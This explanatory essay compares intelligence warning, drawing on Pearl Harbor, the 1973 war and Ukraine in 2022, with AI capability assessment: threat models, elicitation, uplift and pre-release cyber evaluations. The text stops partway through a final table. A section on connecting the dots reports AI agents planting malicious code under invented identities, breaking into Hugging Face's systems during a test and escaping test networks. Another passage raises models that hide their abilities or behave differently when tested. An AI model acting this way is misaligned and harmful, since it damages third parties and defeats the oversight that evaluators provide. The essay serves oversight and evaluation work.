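# How intelligence warning differs from AI capability assessment

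## What intelligence warning and AI capability assessment try to establish

In intelligence warning, analysts tell people who can act when they judge that an adversary may be about to do serious harm. AI capability assessment means finding out what an AI system can do, or help people do, that could cause serious harm. The United States has treated warning as a specialised branch of intelligence since the late 1940s. AI capability assessment is much newer, and AI developers, government institutes and outside research groups share the work. Both are meant to keep people from being surprised by serious harm, and people who worry about AI have borrowed a lot from intelligence warning, especially from its studies of why governments fail to see attacks coming.

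The US House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) discusses testimony by Benjamin Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor, who likened the challenge of AI to the "failure of imagination" that the 9/11 Commission had diagnosed. In October 2026, President Trump put his national intelligence chief in charge of a new White House task force on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), so the way intelligence agencies approach warning may well shape how the US government judges AI systems.

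### An army at a border

Suppose satellite photographs show a country moving four armoured divisions up to its neighbour's border. Its government calls this an exercise. The neighbour's president asks her intelligence service whether the country will attack.

Her analysts can count the tanks and work out roughly how far and how fast the force could advance. That is an estimate of capability, meaning what an actor or a system is able to do. They don't know intent, meaning what the other side's leaders have decided to do, or would do if the chance came. Analysts can't observe a decision directly, and the leaders may be bluffing. The leaders may also not have made up their minds, in which case there is no decision to find yet. The U.S. Air Force's *Glossary* (2015), which takes its wording from joint military doctrine, includes both actions and intent in its definition of warning intelligence,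 which it describes as activities that detect and report urgent information about foreign developments that forewarn of "hostile actions or intention".

Analysts look for indicators, which are observable events that are more likely if a given threat is developing than if it is not. Field hospitals stocking up on blood might be one. If, hypothetically, armies do this before eight in ten invasions but only two in ten exercises, it is four times as likely before an invasion and deserves some weight as evidence. Fuel convoys that appear equally often before invasions and exercises would not help analysts tell which is coming, even if they look just as alarming.

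Cynthia Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* draws on her 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. It traces the method to the Berlin blockade of 1948–1949, when small groups of analysts began listing activities that might precede hostilities. Grabo reserves the word "indication" for evidence that a listed activity is actually happening, and she likes the word because it suggests a symptom without implying certainty.

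An analyst who privately concludes that an army will attack has not yet warned anyone. Grabo treats it as an axiom that a warning must reach the decision-maker and convince him, and that he must trust the people warning him enough to act. In *(Re)defining Warning*, Johnathan Proctor (2023) reviewed the literature for the National Intelligence University and found much the same idea in decades of definitions, which describe warning as a communication that must be both timely and persuasive. He quotes John Bird, a former National Intelligence Officer for Warning: "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." Warning too early can also do harm, since leaders who mobilise for nothing may not listen the next time. In a later monograph, Proctor (2024) describes the purpose more broadly, saying that intelligence services communicate both threats and opportunities to prompt an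 informed response.

Grabo separates tactical warning, which comes when the attack has begun or nobody can call the forces back, from strategic warning, which leaves time for countermeasures. The president could use strategic warning to call up reserves or send an envoy. With tactical warning, she can do little more than tell her commanders to prepare for the attack. Other writers in Proctor's survey distinguish the two by how far ahead the warning comes (months to years for strategic, days to weeks for tactical), by the breadth of the threat, or by the seniority of the person receiving the warning. In practice, Grabo writes, the president would get a series of reports rather than a single warning, and the reports might grow firmer as the indications mounted.

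### A new AI model and a hospital's network

An AI developer has finished training a model and must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. One worry is that somebody could use it to break into a hospital's network. The potential harm is familiar, and the House Intelligence Committee puts hospitals first among the services that ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) can interrupt. The developer needs to know whether the model could help someone carry out such an attack.

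The question concerns an ability, whether or not anyone is planning to use it. The words "help someone" do not specify who is being helped or with what, so assessors need a threat model, which is a stated account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and with what help from an AI system. Theirs might describe three criminals with ordinary computer skills, who would have to get into the network, take over an administrator's account, reach the machines that hold patient records and lock them. The criminals might manage the entry themselves and need the AI system for the rest. A state hacking unit would need less help, possibly none.

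Once the threat model is written down, the assessors can design a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether the system can do a specific thing that would make the harm more likely. They might build a copy of a hospital's network with no internet connection, start the model where the criminals would start, and record how many of the attack's steps it completes.

The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. A model that stalls at the administrator's account when given only an instruction might finish the whole chain if it also has a command line, a place to keep notes and a hundred attempts.

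That test does not measure how much the model would help the three criminals. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, so measuring it requires human participants. Suppose forty volunteers about as skilled as the criminals attack the copied network, half using the model and half using ordinary search tools. If nine of the twenty with the model succeed and two of the twenty without it do, the uplift is 35 percentage points (these figures are also invented). Uplift does not always track capability. A model that cannot complete the break-in alone may still help a novice past the one step that used to stop him. A state unit that can already carry out every step may gain nothing from a model that can do the same.

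The meaning of "warning" has already begun to widen towards cases like AI. Grabo noted that officials had come to expect warning of economic shocks, drug trafficking and terrorism, though she kept the term "warning intelligence" mainly for the threat of military attack. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, written for the Hoover Institution, Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) call for strategic warning of new technologies and their unintended applications, where there may be no hostile plan to uncover. This section keeps to the narrower sense, which involves an adversary, because it makes the contrast with AI capability assessment easier to see.

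### Four ways to be caught out

If an army invades and the president is surprised, newspapers will call it an intelligence failure. Gary Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, finds no commonly agreed definition of the term despite many case studies, and objects that people apply it to decisions that intelligence services never controlled. At least four separate things could have gone wrong in such a case.

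A failure of imagination is a surprise that happens because nobody seriously considered the possibility, even though the evidence may have been available. The president's analysts had photographs of a frozen marsh on the frontier and of engineers laying track across it, but everyone assumed that tanks could only come by the valley road. In the hospital case, the assessors test the model's skill with malicious code, but nobody considers that the model might phone the help desk in a doctor's voice and persuade a member of staff to reveal a password.

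A failure of collection occurs when people know what to worry about but don't get the evidence. In intelligence warning, cloud might hide a railway yard for a week while nobody sends an aircraft to look. In AI capability assessment, assessors might plan to test whether a model can break into a computer network, but the model is released before they run the test.

Misreading happens when someone has the evidence but interprets it wrongly. An analyst might see the blood supplies and attribute them to a realistic exercise, or an assessor might see the model finish the chain and blame a fault in the copied network. Gomez gives the real example of Western services relying heavily on an unreliable Iraqi defector for their picture of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

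Another kind of failure is failure to act, as when a president reads a clear warning and waits, or a developer reads a clear test report and releases the model unchanged. According to Gomez, a 1990 US estimate correctly judged that Yugoslavia would break up in ethnic violence but had no apparent effect on policy. He would not call that an intelligence failure, since policymakers are free to disregard what analysts tell them. That seems right for assigning blame, but anyone trying to prevent the next surprise still has to take failures to act into account.

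These failures also cause one another. Grabo observes that apparent failures of collection often begin with a poor assessment of the threat, because people don't send aircraft to search for a fleet they don't expect. Her example is Pearl Harbor. A rough way to classify a case is to ask what would have prevented the surprise. If the same people, with the same assumptions, would have dismissed twice as many photographs, a lack of photographs did not cause the failure.

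Some cases are still hard to classify. Gomez cites reports that Israeli leaders had Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack of 7 October 2023, and that military leaders dismissed as "fantasies" the assessments that Hamas's training pointed to a large-scale attack. Someone had clearly imagined it, but whether the institution had "seriously considered" it depends on how strictly one reads that phrase. Under a strict reading, failures of imagination are nearly everywhere. It also helps to see warning outcomes as lying on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, as Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary*.

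A surprise can also happen without any intelligence failure. On 9 November 1989, an East German official made muddled remarks about border rules at a press conference. Crowds went to the crossing points, and the Berlin Wall was open within hours. Gomez argues that no intelligence service could have foreseen an effect that the speaker himself did not foresee.

### Where the two tasks differ

Six differences bear on how much the army can teach anyone about the model.

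| | The army at the border | The new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the judgement | A decision, which the leaders may not have made yet | An ability, which the system may already have |
| Access to it | Photographs, intercepted messages, informants | Assessors can run the system itself |
| Number of possible threats | One known adversary with a limited set of plans | Every future user, and every use those users find |
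| Reaction to scrutiny | Commanders hide forces, stage feints and change plans | An open question: some models may behave differently under test |
| Cost of a false alarm | Mobilisation for nothing, and perhaps a war that it provokes | A useful product that people get late, in weaker form or never |
| Cost of a miss | An invasion that finds the defenders unready | Break-ins that may spread before anyone can withdraw the model |

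The table simplifies both fields. Border crises are the classic warning problem, but Grabo thought terrorism was possibly the most difficult kind. An analyst watching for terrorists also faces many possible attackers and plots. Access to AI systems varies too. A developer's staff can retrain a model and inspect its internal workings, while an outside group may get a few days to send it questions.

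Capabilities can also be hard to judge in intelligence work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's article *Surprise, Deception, Denial and Warning* (2013) describes denial and deception as obstacles to judging an opponent's capabilities as well as intentions. For example, a general can park inflatable tanks in a field to make an army look stronger. Whether an AI system can do anything comparable depends partly on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, shown in its reasoning or behaviour, that it is probably being tested.

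### When a lesson carries over

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that may stop a lesson from one applying to the other. Any two cases differ in many ways, and some differences are irrelevant. For example, armies run on diesel and AI models run on electricity, but this doesn't affect whether lessons about failures of imagination apply to AI. A lesson from intelligence carries over if the condition that made it true there also holds for AI, however odd the comparison looks. Without that condition, even a striking resemblance between the two fields is not enough to support the lesson.

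Grabo claims that more facts and first-rate sources do not necessarily give more warning. A flood of reports can bog analysts down in a fast-moving crisis, and an abundance of confirming signs can even make them suspicious, because a real surprise attack ought not to be so obvious. Her reasons assume that evidence arrives faster than people can digest it and that an enemy has a motive to plant some of it. One can check whether the claim applies to the hospital tests by asking whether extra test runs overwhelm the assessors in the same way, and whether anything in the test could mislead them as an enemy would.

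A lesson from intelligence warning also has to be true of intelligence before it can be applied to AI capability assessment, and the historical record makes this hard to establish. Grabo points out that successful warnings tend to go unnoticed because the disaster never happens. The best-known lessons therefore come mostly from failures. A habit found before every disaster may be just as common before the successes that nobody studied, in which case it does not explain the disasters.

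A lesson from intelligence warning that doesn't carry over to AI may still hold for AI for other reasons. Suppose intelligence services learned to protect dissenting analysts because hidden enemies leave evidence that honest people read in opposite ways, and suppose evidence about AI systems turned out to be much less ambiguous. An AI developer might still have good reasons to protect dissenters, such as commercial pressure to release on time, but it would need to argue from those reasons rather than from the history of surprise attacks.

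## Inferring an adversary's intent from indirect signs

When a president's analysts see photographs of a neighbouring country's four armoured divisions near the border, they have to infer what its government intends from what its army does. They list what that government might do, work out what signs each option would produce, look for those signs, weigh what they find, and warn someone who can act.

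### From a list of possibilities to a warning

The analysts' list of what the neighbour might intend could include a full invasion, the seizure of one border town, a bluff to gain something in trade talks, and the exercise that the neighbour has announced. If they leave a possibility off, they will probably miss it later, because they won't have worked out what signs it would produce and nobody will send an aircraft to look for them.

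For each entry, the analysts ask what the neighbour's army would have to do first. A full invasion takes fuel, ammunition, hospitals and bridging equipment, while seizing a town might take one division and a night. The best indicators are steps that an attacker can hardly avoid and that an army on exercise would be unlikely to take, such as clearing lanes through its own minefields. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an essay in the CIA's journal, suggests imagining that an outcome has already happened and working back to the conditions that made it possible. It also advises against writing out a single chain of events, since different chains often lead to the same outcome.

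Analysts collecting evidence have to keep track of where they have looked. If nobody has reported any field hospitals, there may be none, which would be reassuring, or clouds may have blocked overhead imagery all week.

Analysts must then weigh the evidence and decide when to warn. Each extra day of watching makes them surer but leaves the president less time to act. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, illustrate this trade-off with David Kahn's claim that surprise comes from too little time rather than too little information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats the choice as a formal decision problem in which an analyst can alert her principal now or wait to learn more. The better choice depends on the signs so far, how likely each scenario was to begin with, and how fast the crisis is moving.

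### How much a sign is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (chance of the sign if an attack is coming ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)

Suppose the analysts start with odds of 1 to 99 that the neighbour will attack, a probability of 1%. They then see something ten times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

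That figure is low, even though the sign is strong, because far more crises end without an attack than with one. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 crises like this one end in an attack. If the sign appears before half of those attacks and in one in twenty of the other 990 crises, analysts will see it about 5 times before an attack and about 50 times when no attack follows.

The table applies the rule to four observations, each time starting from 1%. All the figures are invented.

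| Observation | Chance if an attack is coming | Chance if it is an exercise | Ratio | Probability of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured divisions at the border | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 1.2% |
| Field hospitals stocking up on blood | 80% | 20% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Engineers clearing lanes through their own minefields | 50% | 5% | 10 | 9.2% |
| No blood stocks, although analysts had a clear view | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.25% |

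When an army regularly exercises near a border, a photograph of its tanks there alarms everyone but barely changes the odds of an invasion. Every invasion starts with divisions at the border, but in this example so do four out of five of the army's exercises. If the army had never exercised there before, the same photograph would be much stronger evidence that it intended to invade.

Two independent signs that each multiply the odds by ten raise the probability from 1% to about 50%, and a third raises it to 91%. This calculation works only if the signs are independent. A single order to begin a large exercise might lead to cancelled leave, active field radios and fuel convoys on the same morning. An analyst who multiplies the odds separately for each of those three reports counts the same order three times.

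Nobody has records of 1,000 similar border crises, so analysts can't fill in such a table with much confidence. The rule is still useful because it makes them ask how often they would see the same signs if no attack were coming.

### Pearl Harbor

Japanese aircraft attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages for more than a year, and people have argued ever since about how the attack could have been a surprise. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) tries to explain the surprise by reconstructing what information officials had before the attack. Wohlstetter was a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), the Pentagon at first classified her manuscript, and for a time she could not read her own research.

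Roberta Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor distinguishes signals from noise. A signal is evidence that points to an adversary's action or to his intention to take it. Noise is irrelevant or inconsistent evidence, including signs that point the wrong way. In September 1941, for instance, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbour. In hindsight, the request looks like preparation for a bombing raid. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, so officials in Washington could reasonably treat it as part of Japan's wider naval spying.

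Wohlstetter found that Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. But the signals pointing to Pearl Harbor were scattered across several agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some of them, secrecy rules kept others from people who needed them, and many got lost in the noise of signs that Japan would advance into Southeast Asia or Siberia. In a later paper, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), she adds that people forget the noise first. Histories of the attack therefore tend to make the signals look much clearer than they were.

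In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling places the trouble earlier in the process. He calls the attack a "supremely ordinary blunder" by a government that was on high alert, and writes, "We just expected wrong." In the extracts that SKMurphy reproduces, he blames a "poverty of expectations". Planners find a possibility strange because they have never considered it seriously, assume that what is strange is improbable, and so see no need to consider it seriously. He also thinks planners forgot that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". The fleet meant to discourage Japan was also the target most worth bombing.

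These two diagnoses are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Analysts need better ways to filter reports if the main problem is noise, and a longer list of possibilities if it is a poverty of expectations. But a longer list creates more noise, because each addition turns some previously irrelevant reports into possible signals. An analyst who takes seriously the possibility of attacks on Hawaii, Panama, Manila and San Diego has to worry about every question the Japanese government asks about a harbour.

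### Egypt and Israel in 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and in 1973 the two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. Israeli military intelligence relied on the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike airfields deep inside Israel, because otherwise Israel's air force would wreck the Egyptian army. It also assumed that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called these assumptions "the conception".

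The conception drew on documents from an excellent source close to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and for a while it described Egyptian thinking correctly. Then, in October 1972, Sadat told his generals that he would fight with the weapons he had. He gave up on retaking all of Sinai by force and planned instead to seize a strip a few miles deep across the canal and recover the rest through diplomacy. Anti-aircraft missiles could protect his army within that strip, so the plan did not require bombers. The Israeli analysts had worked out when Egypt would be ready for a big war but had given little thought to a limited one.

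Egypt could not hide an army on the bank of the Suez Canal, so it made the army's movements a poor guide to its intentions. It called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times in 1973. In the spring, Israel made expensive preparations in response to one apparent build-up, and when no attack came, the officers who had called war unlikely seemed to have been right. On 1 October, the Egyptian army began what it described as an autumn exercise. It announced that it was releasing some of its reservists and let officers apply for leave to go on pilgrimage. It also posted soldiers along the canal to fish and eat oranges where Israeli lookouts could see them. Most of the men who crossed on 6 October learned only that morning that they were going to war, so a spy among them could have given little warning.

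Bayes' rule shows why this worked. If an army calls up reservists roughly every other week in peacetime, one more call-up can at most double the odds of war. The conception did even more damage because it lowered the estimate analysts started from. An analyst who starts at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 can see three independent signs that each multiply the odds by ten and still put the chance of an attack at only 9%.

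Some of the signs were good evidence of a coming attack. In late September, King Hussein of Jordan told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. In the first days of October, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in the south, wrote two reports arguing that the Egyptian exercise was cover for a war, but his superior did not pass them on. On 4 October, the families of Soviet advisers began to leave Egypt and Syria in a hurry, which an exercise would not easily explain. Analysts had an innocent explanation for most of what they saw. For example, Syria might be nervous because Israel had shot down a dozen of its aircraft in September. Each explanation was plausible alone, but the conclusion that no attack was coming required all of them to be true.

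On 5 October, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, was still telling ministers that war was unlikely. That night the Egyptian source met the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him the attack would come the next day. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, before most Israeli reservists had reached the front.

Cases like this led the political scientist Richard Betts to argue, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the people who collect information seldom made the worst mistakes, and that the leaders who receive it, who are busy and have beliefs of their own, made them more often. Evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and someone has to simplify it before anyone can act. Procedures that correct the last mistake tend to cause another. Making analysts quicker to warn, for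 instance, also produces more false alarms. Betts therefore wanted governments to plan on being surprised sometimes. His argument is convincing about intelligence over the long run, but it doesn't show that any particular failure was unavoidable, since Siman-Tov's superior, for example, could have forwarded the reports.

### The warning about Ukraine in 2022

Kern and colleagues mention one recent warning widely regarded as a success. In the autumn of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine for the second time that year. The first build-up had ended in a partial withdrawal. US officials concluded that this one was different and told allies that Russia was planning an invasion with as many as 175,000 troops. In January 2022, they said that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. On 15 February, Moscow announced that some units were going home after exercises, much as Egypt had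 announced the release of its reservists. Washington replied that Russia was adding troops. On 18 February, six days before the invasion began, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack.

The Americans had an advantage over the Israelis of 1973 because they reportedly had sources on Russia's war plans as well as on its troops. Such a detailed plan for a full invasion is much less likely to exist if the deployment is a bluff. The Americans also didn't treat the apparent folly of an invasion as a reason to rule it out. Several European governments saw much of the same evidence and doubted that Putin would attack, partly because his force looked too small to occupy a country of Ukraine's size. The force was too small, but he attacked anyway. The Israelis had reasoned in much the same way in 1973, when they inferred from the limits of Egypt's army that Sadat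 would not attack.

US officials also made a large error in expecting Kyiv to fall within days. They had correctly inferred a secret decision but misjudged the abilities of an army that satellites had been photographing for months, which suggests that capability is not always easier to assess than intent. Washington made the warning public in the hope that Putin would reconsider, but it did not stop the war.

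### Why intent is an unusual thing to look for

A senior analyst told Bobby W. that even from a seat in a foreign country's cabinet meeting, he could not say what that country would do, because so many people and interests would shape the outcome. The leaders themselves often don't know what they will do. According to Kern and colleagues, the Soviet Union decided to invade Afghanistan only in December 1979, the same month it invaded.

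A government can also change its mind. In a passage that SKMurphy quotes, Wohlstetter writes that analysts are reluctant to make bold predictions because they must base them on "moves that are almost always reversible". The Japanese fleet sailed for Hawaii in late November 1941 with orders to turn back if the talks in Washington succeeded. If the talks had succeeded, even an analyst who had predicted the attack from perfect information would have been wrong.

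A warning may change the adversary's decision. If the president mobilises and the neighbour's divisions go home, the mobilisation may have deterred them, or they may only have been on exercise. Scholars call this the paradox of warning, because the most successful warnings leave the same evidence as some mistaken ones. Each side is also guessing what the other side thinks. In the later paper, Wohlstetter points out that the risks an opponent will take depend on what he thinks the risks are, and therefore on how he interprets the people trying to predict his actions.

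Grabo, the Pentagon warning analyst, rejects the old military advice to report what an enemy can do and leave his intentions alone. Leaders want to know whether an attack is likely, and most countries could attack a neighbour on any given day but don't. She also thinks capabilities and intentions are harder to separate than the advice implies, because an exceptional build-up of forces is often the best evidence of what a government intends. Governments seldom pay for extra fuel, bridges and hospitals at a border without a purpose. But build-ups are weaker evidence once they become normal, as Egypt's repeated ones had before the 1973 war.

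An AI model's ability to break into a hospital's network does not depend on a decision that someone has yet to make. Reporting the ability does not make it disappear, and if the developer then retrains the model, assessors can test it again. Criminals who might use the model do have intentions, which the police would have to infer from indirect signs. If a model concealed its abilities during testing, assessors would also face some of the difficulty of reading an adversary.

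### Whether the signs stood out beforehand

Kern and colleagues at Brunel University in London tested the belief, which underlies most accounts of surprise, that the warning signs were there and people missed them. The political scientist James Wirtz has called this the "First Law of Intelligence Failure". It is easy to believe because anyone who searches the files after a disaster will find something that seems to predict it. The researchers asked whether such signs were more common before failures than in quieter times.

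The researchers used declassified US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979 about Iran, where a revolution overthrew the Shah in February 1979, and Afghanistan, which Soviet troops invaded that December. Both events surprised Washington. The researchers collected about 45,000 cables on Iran and 16,000 on Afghanistan, then discarded duplicates and damaged texts. For comparison, they used the years from 1973 to the middle of the decade, which they counted as a period of success because nothing dramatic happened and analysts raised no alarm.

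A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar numbers for cables with similar meanings. To look for signals, the researchers took 90 days of cables at a time and used an algorithm to group similar ones, counting any that fitted no group as outliers. The results depend on how strict the algorithm is, so they tried nine settings and kept only the cables that were outliers in at least three. To look for separate clues that analysts might have pieced together, they calculated the average meaning of each 30 days of cables and how widely the cables spread around it, then searched for abrupt shifts.

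Outliers turned up throughout the period and were slightly more frequent in its first half, well before either crisis. Some from 1978 and 1979 look ominous, such as a report that Ayatollah Khomeini, who went on to lead the revolution, was getting arms from Libya. But others from 1973 and 1976 described student unrest in Iran that came to nothing. Abrupt shifts became more common as the crises approached, but they were no larger than earlier ones. Kern and colleagues conclude that analysts faced a steady flow of ambiguous reports rather than a sudden burst of clear warnings.

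The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only one channel of information and lacks the most secret material. It also includes cables on trade and culture, and one strong outlier is about dried apricots. They ran no significance tests, because no clear date separates success from failure in either country. Without such tests, a slight difference in the number of outliers is hard to interpret, and the researchers report both that the rate differed between periods and that the ratio of signal to noise was roughly constant.

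A bigger problem with treating the result as a refutation of the First Law is that an outlier is an unusual cable, while a signal in Wohlstetter's sense is a cable that points to the coming event and may read like all the others. The law also claims only that some signs existed before each failure, which could be true even if quiet years had just as many unusual cables. The study is better evidence against the stronger belief that the signs stood out at the time and competent people should have spotted them. Even against that belief, the evidence is modest, because the study covers only two countries and one type of document.

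### Connecting the dots about AI

"Connect the dots" became a popular phrase after the 9/11 Commission described how different US agencies had held separate pieces of the plot. An FBI agent in Phoenix had written a memo about suspicious students at Arizona flight schools, and the CIA knew that two al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country. Jen Easterly, who worked in counterterrorism before leading the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, applies the lesson to AI in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026).

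The warning signs Easterly cites come from the summer of 2026. An AI agent from the developer Anthropic tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to trick a person into running it. During a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. Easterly thinks people will dismiss these incidents because neither did serious harm. She compares them to the engineers' warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded and to studies that predicted a tsunami could overwhelm the defences of the Fukushima nuclear plant.

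Easterly proposes that the federal government convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the main American AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation would be and what to do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the evidence for and against each scenario. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says this needs no new agency or law. Her old agency ran a similar arrangement for cyber threats, and she reports that fierce competitors shared information there, although it was hard.

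People who study intelligence have doubts about the lesson she starts from. According to Bobby W., one of the "great deceits" of official inquiries is the claim that the agencies would have got it right if they had had slightly more information and connected it better. The Brunel results also suggest that someone who reads the cables in order, without knowing the outcome, sees many apparent clues that lead nowhere.

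But "connect the dots" combines two pieces of advice. The doubts apply mainly to the first, that analysts should infer a hidden plan from scattered hints, which is difficult for all the same reasons it was in 1973. The second is that organisations should put their reports in one place.

AI assessors can often rely less on indirect signs because they can produce the missing evidence. To learn whether the agent that planted malicious code would do so regularly or only rarely, they can build a copy of the software repository with fictional maintainers, give the agent the same task and run it 200 times. If it tries to plant malicious code in 12 of the runs, they can estimate the rate in that setting at 6%, with a margin of error. Israeli analysts in October 1973 had no way to rerun the first week of that month and measure how often it led to war.

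The US government already has some access for this kind of work. Every major American developer of advanced AI now takes part in voluntary government testing before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By May 2026, the Commerce Department centre responsible for the testing had completed more than 40 assessments. In August, Semafor reported that the government was asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

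However, assessors have to think of a test before they can run it, and incidents often give them the idea. Reports of these incidents can be scattered, as they are in intelligence warning. Hugging Face could see that someone was breaking into its systems, but the agents responsible were OpenAI's, and according to Easterly, OpenAI took several days to realise this. Outsiders may never learn of other incidents. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who says that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents inside their own systems. If three developers each find that an agent has escaped its test network by the same route, each may fix its own network and treat the escape as a local fault. Anyone who saw all three reports would suspect that the behaviour was common and would test other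 models for it.

This part of the 9/11 lesson therefore applies quite directly to AI. Separate organisations hold related reports and have reasons not to share them. Those reasons are now embarrassment and competition rather than secrecy rules, but the effect is much the same. A council like Easterly's would help bring the reports together, and it could order tests to check its suspicions, which the agencies of 2001 could not do.

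Her question about the most dangerous plausible explanation is a decent remedy for Schelling's poverty of expectations. It doesn't help separate signals from noise, because clever people can find an alarming explanation for almost any set of odd events. To judge how alarming three escapes are, the council would need to know whether they happened in three thousand agent runs or three hundred million. Only the companies have those figures, so the council would have to ask for them along with the incident reports.

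Easterly also wants the council to look at intelligence on AI capabilities in China and elsewhere. When a Chinese developer publishes a model for anyone to download, American assessors can run it themselves. If the developer keeps it private, assessors may have little more than satellite photographs of data centres, job advertisements and occasional intercepted messages, which they would have to assess much as the president's analysts assess fuel convoys.

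## Testing an AI system directly

Warning analysts can't rerun a crisis, but if a model fails to break into a copy of a hospital's network, assessors can restore the network and let the model try again with better tools or more time. This makes AI capability assessment easier than warning in some ways. However, although a success shows that a model can do a task, a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the assessors may not have found the way to get the model to do it.

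### From a threat model to a threshold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows most of the steps in an evaluation. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

AISI began with a threat model in which an attacker had already got into the network of a small, weakly defended company and was directing an AI model to take over the rest of it.

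AISI then needed a proxy task, a task that assessors can run safely in place of the harmful one. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover of the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Nobody watches the network for intruders, it lacks defensive software that real companies often have, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

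AISI next tried to elicit Mythos Preview's capabilities by letting each run use up to 100 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving as it neared that limit, so AISI expects a higher limit would have produced better results.

AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its collection of shorter hacking tasks, and acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what they can do. The cap keeps results comparable from year to year. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. Even with the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and when AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time too.

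Models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can take different routes from the same starting point, and assessors need to run each test repeatedly. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed all 32. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the runs are independent, three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

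Assessors also have to decide how to score a run. Across its ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A pass-or-fail score would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that never got past the first step. But an average can make a model look more dangerous than it is, since criminals who get stuck one step before reaching the patient records can't lock them.

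Finally, someone compares the results with a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has decided in advance to take extra precautions. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking in either of two ways. One is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Even when the measurements are good, someone has to judge what counts as "many" or "hardened".

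In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. By September, it was preparing to release Astra as a Critical-level model. The August wording sensibly places the burden of proof on ruling out danger, because a developer that waited for proof of danger would clear every model its testers had failed to push hard enough.

### Changing one thing at a time

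Because a model is software, assessors can run many identical copies and change one factor in half of them. If the two halves perform differently over enough runs to make chance an unlikely explanation, the assessors can attribute the difference to that factor.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions and involve nothing dangerous. Humans can solve all of them, and the score depends on both finishing and how few actions a player needs.

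ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same plain interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. On the same day, ARC Prize published best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

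Those two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so they differ in two respects. The full results separate those differences.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
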